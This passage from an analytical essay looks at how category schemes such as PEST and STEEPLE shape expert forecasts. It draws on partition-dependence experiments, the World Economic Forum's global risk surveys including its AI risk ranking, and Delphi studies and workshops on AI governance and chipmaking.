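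On this account, naming the parts matters because it reminds people of evidence. The university team's economist might forget about cyberattacks until she reads the word. But a split can raise the total even when people need no reminder. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a test of this by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen. Some people judged the probability that a business school other than Wharton would be the next to top a magazine's ranking. Spelling this out as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" did not raise the answer, since these rivals were obvious. Asking for a separate probability for each, on its own line, did raise the total.

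The number of answer lines therefore had an effect of its own. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally among the possibilities in front of them and then adjust for what they know, but not far enough. With n possibilities, each starts with 1/n. Their answers then depend on how somebody has divided the possibilities into categories, which is called partition dependence. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat such an answer as a mixture of two parts, which can be written as

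P = (1 − w) × E + w × k/n

Here E is the share the respondent would give on the evidence alone, n is the number of answer lines, and k is the number of those lines that belong to the subject. The weight w ranges from 0, where the respondent ignores the layout, to 1, where only the layout affects the answer.

Two of Fox and Clemen's experiments allow a rough estimate of w. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision analysis for a living, forecast how many members the society would have in five years. Everyone had five ranges, but "more than 1,000" was a single range for half of them and was divided into four for the others. In the other experiment, MBA students who had studied probability forecast the year-end values of the NASDAQ and Jakarta stock indices. "4,000 or below" was one range out of four in one version and three out of four in the other. The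 table gives the median answers, with the equal share in brackets. The estimate of w is the difference between the median answers divided by the difference between the equal shares.

| Forecast | Answer with one range | Answer with several ranges | Implied weight of the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (20%) | 27% (80%) | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ ends the year at 4,000 or below | 25% (25%) | 50% (75%) | 0.5 |
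| The Jakarta index ends the year at 4,000 or below | 25% (25%) | 75% (75%) | 1 |

These weights come from medians of different groups, so they don't describe any individual, but their order is more informative. The students rated their knowledge of NASDAQ at 7 out of 10 and of the Jakarta index at 0, and for Jakarta the typical student's answer just repeated the layout. Professionals forecasting the size of their own society relied on the layout least, but their answer still more than doubled when the ranges changed.

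The stock index experiment largely rules out the possibility that students took the ranges as a hint about the index. Such an inference would normally be reasonable, since the designer of a form with four ranges above 1,000 presumably thinks such numbers possible. But the students themselves wrote the name of each index above a set of ranges, according to whether their telephone number ended in an odd or an even digit, so they could see that the ranges had nothing to do with the index. Experts in a real survey have no such assurance, and may take a second economic heading as a sign that the organisers worry about money.

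Knowledge appears to weaken the equal split, yet the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment did not do much better than the students. The two findings may concern different skills. People who know the subject can tell likely branches from unlikely ones, so their estimates move further from equal shares. To notice a missing branch, they have to think of something the page doesn't mention, and 15 years of garage work seem to help less with that.

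The fault-tree figures also suggest that equal shares are only part of the explanation. In the full tree, each of the seven branches should receive at least w/7. Since "all other problems" received only 7.8 per cent, w can't have been above about 0.55. With that weight, the formula predicts that "all other problems" would rise to about 29 per cent in the pruned tree, but it reached only about 16. Forgetting and ambiguity could account for the remainder. (The formula fits better if people leave "all other problems" out when they divide the probability equally, which is possible because it is a remainder and not a cause.)

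A similar bias appears when people judge importance. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues report, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt had business students divide weights among what mattered to them in a job. "Job security" received 0.30. When another group saw it split into "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", the parts received 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44. When there were four or more weights to assign, about four in five students made their largest more than three times their smallest, so they were not just weighting everything equally. This matters for a team that asks experts how important each PEST heading is before deciding how many projections to give it. If economics already has two lines on the form, its larger total will seem to justify the split.

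### A simplified example with PEST headings

Suppose a survey asks what share of the major disruptions of the next ten years will start under each PEST heading, and the four answers must add to 100 per cent. One respondent gives a weight of 0.6 to the evidence and 0.4 to an equal split. On the evidence, she would put 40 per cent of the disruptions under technology. An equal split would put 25 per cent there. Her answer is

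0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 = 34 per cent

The organisers now replace "technological" with "digital technology" and "other technology". On the evidence, she would put 25 per cent of the disruptions under the first and 15 per cent under the second, so her view of technology as a whole is the same as before. But there are now five headings, and an equal split gives each of them 20 per cent:

- Digital technology: 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 20 = 23 per cent
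- Other technology: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 per cent

The two answers add up to 40 per cent, six points more than before, and the total for the other three headings falls from 66 to 60 per cent.

The new total matches the evidence by coincidence, because two equal shares out of five also make 40 per cent. If the evidence had put 20 per cent of disruptions under technology, the split would have moved her answer from 22 to 28 per cent, further from the evidence.

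More generally, splitting one of n headings into m parts raises the total for that subject by

w × (m / (n + m − 1) − 1/n)

The first fraction is also the share of questions that a split heading receives under equal quotas, as happened with economics in the football survey. Splitting a heading can therefore give its subject more questions in one kind of survey and a higher probability in another.

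Longer acronyms lower the estimates for headings that are not split. If the evidence still puts 40 per cent of disruptions under technology, the same respondent answers 34 per cent with PEST, 32 with STEEP, about 31 with PESTLE and about 30 with STEEPLE. The differences are small, but a reader comparing two surveys could easily mistake a drop from 34 to 30 per cent for a change in expert opinion.

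A team can check for the problem by giving half its respondents four headings and the other half five. In the example, the answers differ by 6 points and the equal shares by 15, so w is 6/15, or 0.4. Removing the effect of the equal split from the first answer gives (34 − 0.4 × 25) / 0.6, or 40 per cent, which is the figure the evidence supports. Real answers are noisier, and a panel of thirty, with only fifteen people in each half, is too small for this. Clemen and Ulu propose a related correction based on their own model and report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence.

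### Surveys that ask for one probability at a time

The calculation applies only when respondents divide a whole among the headings. In the logistics survey, an expert who gave 70 per cent to paperless transport could also give 70 per cent to global sourcing, since both might happen. Adding another technological projection would not have required experts to lower their estimates for the economic ones. PEST could influence these estimates mainly through the choice of which projections experts were asked to judge.

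An estimate for a single projection has its own equal split, between the development happening and not happening. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed how easily wording brings this out, in experiments that Fox and colleagues summarise. Students gave a median answer of 30 per cent when asked how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, but 15 per cent when asked how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven.

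Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans online. The original experiments had only 20 to 74 people in each condition. Most of the results replicated, but the effects were weaker. The replication supported the original finding about a job applicant, for whom people gave a median probability of success of 40 per cent with the two-way wording and 23 per cent with the other wording. It found no consistent support for the effect in one of the weather-style questions about unfamiliar events or in an experiment on betting, where 23 per cent had originally taken a risky option after the two-way wording and 11 per cent after the other.

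The evidence is thus stronger for effects on the probabilities people state than for effects on how they use them. Research on shopping decisions fits this pattern. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) used a set-up in which earlier researchers had reported an effect, and found that arbitrary groupings did not reliably shape what people chose. The 2018 paper did not dispute partition dependence in general. Ding and Feldman cite a later successful replication of the earlier work, so the question remains open.

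Most Delphi projections use the two-way form. If the respondent in the worked example keeps her weight of 0.4 on an equal split, a development that should get 10 per cent gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50, or 26 per cent, and one that should get 90 per cent gets 74. Her estimates move towards 50 per cent whatever heading the projection is under, and they move most for wildcards, which should get the most extreme figures. This could be one reason why the logistics projections without agreement averaged between 40 and 60 per cent, though averaging the estimates of people who disagree produces the same result.

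Showing experts the group's answers would not remove such a bias, because they all fill in the same form, which shifts their answers and the median in the same direction. Asking for a range doesn't avoid it either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities and still showed partition dependence.

Even a better form can pull answers towards an equal split across its options. Asking the logistics experts to divide 100 per cent among lower, similar and higher trade barriers would have changed their starting point for lower barriers from a half to a third. If the evidence supported 20 per cent, the respondent in the example would say 32 per cent on the original form and about 25 per cent on the new one. The three-way question is still better, but its results can't be compared directly with those from the original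 question.

How far these findings apply to foresight is a matter of judgment. The forecasts of stock indices and the society's membership are the closest to foresight, but they look at most five years ahead and concern published numbers. The fault-tree studies asked about the causes of a familiar problem, and Bond and colleagues asked about people's own wishes. None of the respondents used PEST headings or revised an answer after seeing other people's reasons. Partition dependence should, if anything, be stronger in a survey about 2040, since even experts know little about that year, but this is an inference from how knowledge affected answers in the experiments.

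The fault-tree studies probably apply best to foresight questionnaires, because a missing projection is as easy to overlook as a missing branch. Students and mechanics in those studies gave far too small a share to "anything else", so experts asked what share of major disruptions will come from "anything else" would probably underestimate it too. An empty box where experts can name what is missing doesn't require a percentage. The logistics experts raised a pandemic in boxes meant for something else, and they might have raised more if they had been warned that most people miss half of what matters.

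## The World Economic Forum's yearly survey of global risks

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, has published experts' views of global risks since 2006. It sorts the risks under five headings: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. These are close to STEEP, but "geopolitical" replaces "political", so some domestic political risks, such as the loss of civil rights, are classed as societal. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on an August and September 2025 survey of 1,302 people from business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society.

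### Sixty-six ratings and one vote

From a fixed list of 33 risks, respondents pick the one they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also rate the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, so a full response contains 66 ratings. The Forum ranks the risks by their average ratings. Respondents can name a risk they think is missing.

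The Forum chooses the list of risks before the survey and revises it from year to year. In 2025 it added "online harms" in response to trends in technology. The Forum publishes a definition and a category for each risk, but no rule for choosing the category. The list has nine economic risks, eight societal, six environmental, six technological and four geopolitical, so there is no sign of a quota for each category.

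Respondents rate the "likely impact" of each risk, which combines probability and severity, two judgments that a Delphi survey usually separates. A respondent may give a low score because she thinks a risk is improbable, or because she thinks it is probable but mild. The risks also have no thresholds, so "inflation" could mean a rate of 4 per cent or 40 per cent.

Small differences in rank mean little. On the ten-year list, the risk in 5th place averages 5.28 and the one in 19th place 4.57, so neighbouring ranks between them are about 0.05 points apart on average. With about 1,100 people rating severity in the 2026 edition and 780 the year before, chance alone could easily move a risk's average by more than that.

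### Four risks with more than one possible heading

| Risk | Official heading | Rank over 2 and 10 years | Other headings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | Geopolitical | 1st, 19th | Economic, because governments fight with tariffs, sanctions, subsidies and currency measures |
| Misinformation and disinformation | Technological | 2nd, 4th | Societal, because the definition concerns public distrust of facts and authority |
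| Infectious diseases | Societal | 27th, 22nd | Environmental, because many diseases come from animals and a changing climate affects their spread |
| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | Economic | 22nd, 23rd | Technological, because the internet, satellites and power supplies fail; environmental or geopolitical, if a storm or an attack is the cause |

The official headings don't follow a single sorting rule. Geoeconomic confrontation is classed by its cause, rivalry between states, and infectious diseases by the people they harm. Misinformation seems to be classed as technological because of how it spreads, although people spread false stories long before computers. Disruption to infrastructure has several causes, so sorting it by cause would mean splitting it into several risks.

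Some definitions also overlap. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory fits both infectious diseases, a societal risk, and biological hazards, a geopolitical one. A respondent who fears such an accident can raise either score or both.

How the World Economic Forum categorizes risks matters most when it describes whole categories. In *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), the Forum observes that no economic risk has reached the ten-year top ten in the past five years. Geoeconomic confrontation was 9th on that list in both 2022 and 2023, so the observation would be false if that risk counted as economic. An economic risk would also lead the two-year list for 2026. Counting inequality of wealth and income as economic, rather than societal as the Forum does, would put another economic risk in 7th place on both 2026 lists.

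Averaging the published ranks shows how much can depend on one risk:

| Heading | Number of risks | Average rank over 2 years | Average rank over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical | 4 | 14.8 | 20.3 |
| Societal | 8 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Technological | 6 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Environmental | 6 | 18.7 | 9.2 |
| Economic | 9 | 19.3 | 24.4 |

Over two years, geopolitical risks have the highest average position. If geoeconomic confrontation were classified as economic instead, the geopolitical average would go from 14.8 to 19.3, the lowest of the five categories, and the economic average would improve to 17.5, even though respondents' opinions of each risk stayed the same.

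The Forum's claim that economic risks are rising depends less on how risks are categorized. On the two-year list, economic downturn and inflation each rose eight places from the previous edition, asset bubbles seven, critical infrastructure four and supply chains three. Four of these rises would remain in the economic category if infrastructure were classed as technological. Classing geoeconomic confrontation as economic would add another rise of eight places.

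The ten-year evidence is weaker. Six economic risks rose by a total of 14 places, but most rose by only two or three, and crime alone fell by 14. Crime's fall in the ranking may be due more to a change in its definition than to a change in criminal activity.

### AI in 30th place and in 5th

The list has one entry for AI, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which it classes as technological. The entry covers any harm, intended or not, that advances in AI cause to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. It ranks 30th over two years, with an average severity of 3.50, and 5th over ten years, with an average of 5.28. No other risk rises as many places between the two rankings.

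The World Economic Forum suggests that the two-year rank may be low because respondents think the harm from AI is still distant, or because they treat AI as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

Suppose two respondents both give AI a 3 over two years. One expects it to do little harm by then. The other expects AI-generated fakes to wreck an election, but she has already counted that harm in her 7 for misinformation and uses the AI rating only for other harms. The average AI rating doesn't show that she is much more concerned about AI than the first respondent. A third respondent might count the fakes under both risks and give each a 7, which the definitions also allow.

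Several other entries can include harm from AI. The definition of unemployment includes people displaced by automation, and the definition of misinformation includes fabricated content. The Forum's chapter on AI discusses lost jobs, false information and military mistakes, all of which fit under other entries. It also discusses people losing control to AI systems, which has no obvious place except under the AI entry.

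Overlap between risks, however, is a poor explanation for AI's climb from 30th on the two-year list to 5th on the ten-year list. The same 33 risks appear on both lists, so someone who records AI-generated fakes under misinformation can do so on both, yet the average AI rating rises by 1.78 points. Either respondents expect the harm to grow a lot after the first two years, or their ten-year ratings include more harms that fit nowhere else, such as loss of control. The climb is therefore a better guide to what people expect later than the 30th place is to what they fear now.

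The averages also hide a worried minority. About one respondent in eleven rated the severity of AI risk at 6 or 7 over two years, compared with about half over ten years. When respondents had to choose one likely crisis for 2026, 4 per cent chose AI, which put it 8th. AI can rank 8th here and 30th for severity because the vote counts only the respondents who chose AI over every other risk, while the average includes everyone's rating.

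In a separate Forum survey, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the following two years. AI was among the top five in 20 countries and came first in three, which is another reason not to read its 30th place in the expert ranking as general indifference. The question and respondents were different, so the results don't contradict that ranking, although both cover much the same period.

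The Forum could test for overlap by telling a random half of its respondents to count every harm from AI in the AI rating, even if the harm also fits another risk. With about 550 people in each half, the test could usually detect a difference of a quarter of a point. A higher two-year score for AI in the half given this instruction would mean that respondents had been counting some of their concern about AI under other risks. Otherwise, low concern would be the better explanation.

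### An outlook for each heading

In the 2026 edition, the Forum also asked about the headings themselves. Respondents described the outlook under each as calm, stable, unsettled, turbulent or stormy over the next two years and the next ten. Between 903 and 916 people answered for each heading.

Respondents were gloomiest about geopolitics over two years, with nearly two-thirds choosing "turbulent" or "stormy", and about the environment over ten years, with nearly three-quarters choosing those answers. Technology had the largest share of "calm" or "stable" answers over two years, at 32 per cent, and still stood out over ten, at 18 per cent.

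With this question, a heading's result no longer depends on how many risks the Forum has put under it, as it does when the ranks are averaged. Respondents also don't have to divide a fixed total among the headings, so the usual form of partition dependence, in which each heading starts with an equal share, is less likely. But respondents still decide what each heading covers. Someone worried about tariffs could express that in the geopolitical outlook, the economic one or both.

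Technological risks have the second-highest average position on the ten-year severity list, yet the technological outlook is the one respondents most often describe as calm or stable. One possible reason is that a technological outlook includes new medicines and cheaper energy, while every risk on the list is a harm by definition. Another is that the outlook answers are worded in terms of global catastrophes, and a respondent may expect misinformation to do serious damage without causing a catastrophe.

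The Forum therefore can't use the new question to learn which risks worry people or whether a heading is well chosen. The question may become more useful if it is repeated, since a change in one heading's outlook would not depend on which risks the Forum had moved into or out of that heading, but the 2026 results have no earlier year for comparison.

### Cybercrime moves twice

The number of risks on the list has changed often. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* added geoeconomic confrontation and the harm that pollution does to health, bringing the total to 37. The 2023 edition had 32 risks, the 2024 edition had 34, and the next two editions had 33 each.

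The largest recent revision is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025*. The Forum split "inequality or lack of economic opportunity" into two risks, merged unemployment into the second, and merged terrorism into armed conflict. The concentration of technological power, previously a technological risk, became part of an economic one, "concentration of strategic resources and technologies". In 2026 that is the highest-ranked economic risk on the ten-year list, so the economic category's highest ranking is partly due to a risk that used to be classed as technological.

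Cybercrime also moved from technological to economic in 2025, when the Forum added it to "illicit economic activity" and put the word "crime" in the name. A year later it was back under technological:

| Edition | Risk that included cybercrime | Ten-year rank of crime and illicit economic activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cyber insecurity (technological) | 31st |
| 2025 | Crime and illicit economic activity (economic) | 15th |
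| 2026 | Cyber insecurity (technological) | 29th |

Crime rose 16 places when the survey added cybercrime to its definition and fell 14 when the survey removed it. Respondents' views of crime may also have changed, but that alone can't easily explain two large moves in opposite directions, each in the same year as a matching change in definition. The new word in the risk's name doesn't explain the fall, because the name still included "crime" in 2026. The cyber risk itself hardly moved between 2025 and 2026, going from 9th to 8th in the ten-year ranking, but it was already near the top and had little room to rise.

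The World Economic Forum described crime in 2025 as a significant area of concern because it had risen 16 places. In 2026 it reported crime's fall as the largest on the ten-year list. Neither passage mentions cybercrime. In its 2026 methods appendix, the Forum describes the change to the cyber risk as a new name for clarity and says the basic concept of each risk has stayed "broadly consistent", but the definitions show that cybercrime moved as well.

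Splitting a risk can also divide its votes when respondents choose a single crisis. In 2026, inequality received 3 per cent of the votes and lack of economic opportunity 2 per cent. Had the Forum kept them together, they might have received about 5 per cent and drawn level with economic downturn, which came 6th. Armed conflict, by contrast, is one category that combines the votes of people worried about wars between states, civil wars, coups and terrorism. Until the 2025 edition, respondents could choose up to five risks instead of one, and they chose from a separate list of 20.

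Comparisons over five years are affected by even larger changes in the survey. The Forum's review compares extreme weather's rank over the two-year period in 2022, when it was 1st, with its rank in 2026, when it was 4th. But respondents in 2022 said when a risk would become a critical threat, while those in 2026 rated how severe it would be. For the longer period, the 2022 respondents chose nine risks and ranked them. Climate action failure, which ranked 3rd over two years in 2022, was no longer on the list in 2026.

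The same heading can cover different subjects over 20 years. The technological risks of 2006 included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. Pollution was added in 2009 as a risk covering dirty air and the tiny particles in products such as paint and cosmetics. In its 2025 edition, the Forum matched earlier risks to its current list to compare their average ranks and how much those ranks varied. It found technological risks among the most volatile, but acknowledged that this could be because the current set is new. It expects the technological category to change again.

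The 2025 and 2026 surveys best show the advantage of a stable list, because 32 of the 33 risk names stayed the same. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from 9th to 1st in the two-year ranking, with the same seven-point scale and no announced change to its name or definition. The respondents were not all the same people, but they came from the same kinds of organisation. This rise is much better evidence of a change in opinion than the rise and fall of crime.

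A fixed list would also have drawbacks, since it would still include electromagnetic fields and have no entry for AI. When the Forum needs to reword a risk, it could give half the respondents the old wording and half the new wording for one year. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much of any jump came from the wording.

### The map of links

The Forum addresses overlapping headings by mapping how risks lead to one another. Each respondent sees ten risks drawn at random from the 33 and, for each one, chooses up to five others it might trigger. In 2026, 934 people named at least one consequence. On the map, a risk appears larger the more often respondents linked it to others, as cause or consequence, and the line between two risks is thicker the more often respondents named one as a consequence of the other. The Forum leaves out links that fewer than 25 per cent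 of respondents identified.

About 283 of the 934 respondents would have seen any given risk, so around 70 people presumably have to choose a link for it to appear. If respondents had picked five of the 32 available consequences at random, about 16 per cent would have picked any given one. The threshold therefore removes many links that could be due to chance, along with some real ones that only specialists would know.

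The map can record that an economic risk leads to a societal one, which a list under headings cannot. For the second year running, inequality has more connections than any other risk, followed closely by economic downturn. A reader who looked only at the economic heading would miss how often respondents linked economic risks to inequality, which the survey classes as societal.

The map shows links between AI and 13 other risks. These include all five of the other technological risks and eight of the 27 under other headings, such as unemployment, inequality and disruptions to infrastructure. A random selection of 13 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including all five technological risks. The technological heading therefore reflects something about how respondents see AI, even though most of the risks linked to it are under other headings.

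The Forum names misinformation and armed conflict as risks in which respondents may have included AI, but only the first is among the 13. The explanation is therefore somewhat more convincing for misinformation than for armed conflict. This evidence is indirect, because respondents were asked what AI might trigger, not where they had counted its effects.

The map can't correct the severity scores. It doesn't show how much of misinformation's rating is due to AI, and the Forum doesn't use the links to adjust any ranking. A broadly defined risk can also attract more links than a narrow one. Inequality, for instance, includes growing poverty and economic polarisation, so many events could plausibly trigger it. The map also uses the same 33 entries, so changing them changes the links respondents can draw.

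### Criticism of the respondents and their perceptions

The Strategy Bridge's review of the 2021 edition, *#Reviewing The 2021 Global Risks Report*, objects that respondents judge risks outside their own field. An environmental activist, for example, may rate geopolitical risks low because she knows little about them. The review also criticises the sample, which was 73 per cent men and 23 per cent women and included few young people.

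By 2026 women made up 40 per cent of respondents, but only 11 per cent of respondents were under 30, and more than half lived in Europe or North America. The Forum answers part of the criticism by publishing separate rankings by age and type of organisation. Younger respondents, for instance, ranked misinformation above geoeconomic confrontation over a two-year horizon. The Forum also records respondents' areas of expertise, and rankings by expertise would test the reviewer's main objection more directly.

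Another criticism comes from employees of Zurich Insurance Group, a longstanding partner on earlier editions. In *Misperceptions of Risk*, Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach (2024) compare the rankings with data on the risks themselves. The logistics survey included a pandemic only as a wildcard, while this survey covers it under a regular entry, infectious diseases. In 2024 that entry ranked 23rd over two years and 19th over ten, down from 6th two years earlier. Epidemic risk stayed roughly flat in the data they use, and they conclude that perceived risk fell as the memory of Covid-19 faded.

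They are probably right about the direction, but the size of the fall is less certain. In 2022 respondents ranked nine risks from a longer list, so the two positions come from different questions. The epidemic data depend partly on how vulnerable countries are and how well they can cope, both of which usually change slowly. The article also recommends Zurich's own risk-assessment tool for examining such data, so its authors have an interest in the contrast.

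The World Economic Forum presents its report as a range of possible futures, meant to help people prevent and manage risks, and does not claim to forecast. That is a reasonable defence against the complaint that perceptions differ from data, since a survey can accurately record what people fear even when their fears are misplaced. The defence is weaker for crime and AI, where the ranking may not show what people fear.

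## Surveys and workshops about the future of AI

AI is one of 33 risks in the World Economic Forum's survey. PEST poses a different problem for a survey only about AI, because the survey's subject already falls under the technological heading.

Suppose a team wants to ask whether call centres will employ half as many people, whether a faked video will decide a national election, whether teenagers will confide in chatbots more than in friends, and whether a model will pass a certain medical exam. All four questions are technological if the team sorts them by where the change starts. Sorting by effects makes the first three economic, political and social, and leaves only technical milestones such as the exam under the technological heading.

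Capability milestones alone can give a misleading picture of the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Other methods in the report now put comparable systems in the 2030s, so the survey's dates are outdated, but a team that asked only about capability would have missed the 69-year gap between the two medians.

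Technology can also overshadow the other categories in research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Talk Futures*, screened 2,621 influential papers and found 205 that discussed the future in any depth. They suspected that the technology factor in STEEPLE "eclipses others" in such work, and many of the papers did rely mainly on technology to imagine the future, as one would expect in a field about computers. They also found that STEEPLE had no place for an individual's experience of a technology, which many of the papers described, so they added one to their own framework. The question about teenagers and chatbots would fit there better than under "social".

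### How AI surveys are usually arranged

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes most Delphi work on AI as organised by sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. It cites a 2025 review of recent Delphi studies on AI by Alon and colleagues. A survey about AI in pathology laboratories, for example, has less need for PEST categories, because the laboratory's work already suggests what to ask. But it will probably leave out anything that affects all sectors, such as the price of computing power.

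*Brace for Impact* (2024) started with open questions instead of PEST categories. Thirty experts on AI or world politics named more than 1,900 factors that might shape the world up to 2040, and two further rounds reduced these to scenarios. The results are grouped under AI and geopolitics, and economic and social changes mostly appear as consequences of these two. This grouping shows causes better than four parallel headings do. However, the two topics were chosen before the experts answered, so the results don't show that the experts would have divided the future this way.

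For an explicit use of PESTLE on AI, the clearest example is a scoring exercise rather than a Delphi survey. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, assessed how AI affects the organisations that turn climate data into advice for farmers, cities and insurers. Their grid has 72 items:

3 layers × 6 headings × 2 outlooks × 2 segments = 72

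The layers are data, models and computing infrastructure. The outlooks are risk and opportunity. The segments are the producers of basic climate information and the services that adapt it for users. The four researchers independently scored the items themselves from 1 to 4 and derived a consensus score.

Each heading gets 12 items, so technology can't take up more than a sixth of the grid. Larosa and colleagues also defined the headings to suit their subject. "Political" covers who owns and controls the AI, while "technological" covers technical and material requirements. Every row is therefore about AI, not just the technological one. Pairing each risk with an opportunity also guards against the one-sidedness of the logistics survey, which asked only about lower trade barriers.

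The drawback is that every cell needs an entry, even if there is nothing worth saying about, for example, the legal opportunities of computing infrastructure. The scale starts at 1, so it has no score for "nothing here". The categories also overlap. The researchers' main worry, that public services depend on a few private and mostly foreign computing companies, is political because it concerns control, economic because it concerns price, and legal because American law can reach data held by American companies. A reader who adds up the scores could count it three times.

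### Four domains for the semiconductor industry

*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held over two days in early 2025 about the companies that make computer chips, including the chips that AI runs on. Of the 18 experts who took part, nine came from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Six attended both days. Sony and the chip maker Infineon helped to organise the workshop.

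The first day had no STEEPLE headings. Groups took two or three stages of the supply chain, listed what could go wrong at each, rated how likely and how severe the risks were, and proposed remedies. On the second day they imagined the industry in 2030 and beyond, and each of two groups worked out an ideal future. Only then did they receive a version of STEEPLE, cut from seven domains to four:

- Technological: which technologies or materials make this future possible, and what new risks do they bring?
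- Political and legal: how do government policies, laws and restrictions shape it?
- Environmental: what happens to emissions, resources and pollution?
- Social and ethical: how does it affect workers, communities and consumers, as well as privacy and intellectual property?

Two of the four domains each combine two STEEPLE headings, and none corresponds to the economic heading. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues call their version "simplified" and give no other reason for the omission. Limited time may have been a reason, since the exercise shared a two-hour session with two other exercises.

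Economic matters came back anyway, under all four domains and in both futures:

| Domain | Future driven by climate change and competition | Future driven by regulation and cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Germanium and gallium may be hard to obtain | One player may monopolise technology and knowledge |
| Political and legal | Countries make more trade agreements and exchange money and materials | Governments stabilise markets, fund chosen kinds of innovation and practise a different protectionism |
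| Environmental | Cheaper AI raises the demand for energy | Sustainability goals may have to wait until the market changes |
| Social and ethical | Automation removes manufacturing jobs | Wealth is better distributed and taxes are lower, but costs rise |

The experts thought of markets, jobs and prices without an economic heading, but nothing required them to check whether their proposals were economically feasible. The second future combines lower taxes with more public money for innovation, and the worksheet had no question about who would pay. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues say that future work should weigh the proposed measures against their costs. An economic heading would have been an easy way to start, though a group with so little time might have filled it with more wishes.

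The technological domain did little to distinguish the two futures, as one might expect in a workshop about a technology. Both groups named AI, photonics (computing with light) and quantum computing as what would make their future possible.

The most useful result came from sorting the first day's notes. Four researchers coded them into nine groups of challenges, and a note could belong to more than one. "Labor risk given competitors emerging in other areas", for instance, counts as a problem of both moving factories and human rights. The researchers then used the overlaps to find where a challenge in one group caused trouble in another. In one chain, governments want their own chip factories, so regions duplicate each other's plants. The industry loses scale and specialisation, and uses more water and energy as a result. This chain links politics to the environment through economics, which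 the four domains leave out.

Arnez-Jordan and colleagues state that the three tensions they report are their own synthesis, and participants did not rate the strength of any link. Still, allowing multiple labels per note took little extra effort and preserved connections that a single label would have hidden.

### A survey built around disputes

In a Policy Delphi, the organisers set out the range of positions on a policy question and the reasons for them, without trying to bring the experts to agreement. The variant dates from 1970. *The art in policy Delphi practice* reviews more than a hundred exercises that used it and identifies 14 decisions their organisers had to make. The organisers of any such survey must decide whom to invite, since a group that shares one position can't provide the full range.

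Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance between April and June 2024, while EU institutions were still deciding how to apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They invited 203 people. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both, so 29 people took part in all. Academics, think tanks and policymakers were well represented, but only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

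The first round used 18 questions to identify the issues that divided experts, and the second used 12 questions about particular policies. Respondents did not see the first round's results in full and did not revise their answers. The study was therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi as usually defined, and it can't show whether anybody changed their mind. The researchers chose this design to let new people join and to avoid pressure towards a group view.

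Eight first-round questions asked for both probability and desirability, on scales from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
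| Public infrastructure and open-source systems are central to the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Robust global governance of AI exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict larger models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and investors away | 2.64 | 1.86 |

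Ojanen and colleagues point out a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected, especially for global governance and citizen participation. The gap is real, but they overstate it by saying the experts found these two the most improbable. Both had average probability ratings close to the neutral point of 3, and two other statements scored lower. The contrast with the logistics executives is still striking, because the executives welcomed nearly everything they thought probable.

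The researchers' measure of consensus also needs care. They add up the two most common neighbouring answers and call 80 per cent or more a high consensus. On restricting larger models, nine of the 22 respondents answered "unlikely" and nine chose the neutral middle, so 82 per cent counted as agreeing, although half of them had taken no side. If one of those 18 had answered "likely" instead, the consensus would have been medium.

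### Where the experts split

In the second round, experts disagreed most about a new international scientific body for AI. Its average importance was 3.42, slightly above the midpoint of the five-point scale. The standard deviation was 1.57, out of a possible maximum of about 2 if half the group chose 1 and the other half 5. The question may have caused some of this split, because it offered two models in one item. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews research that others have done, while CERN, the European physics laboratory, does its own. An expert might want one and think the other a waste of money.

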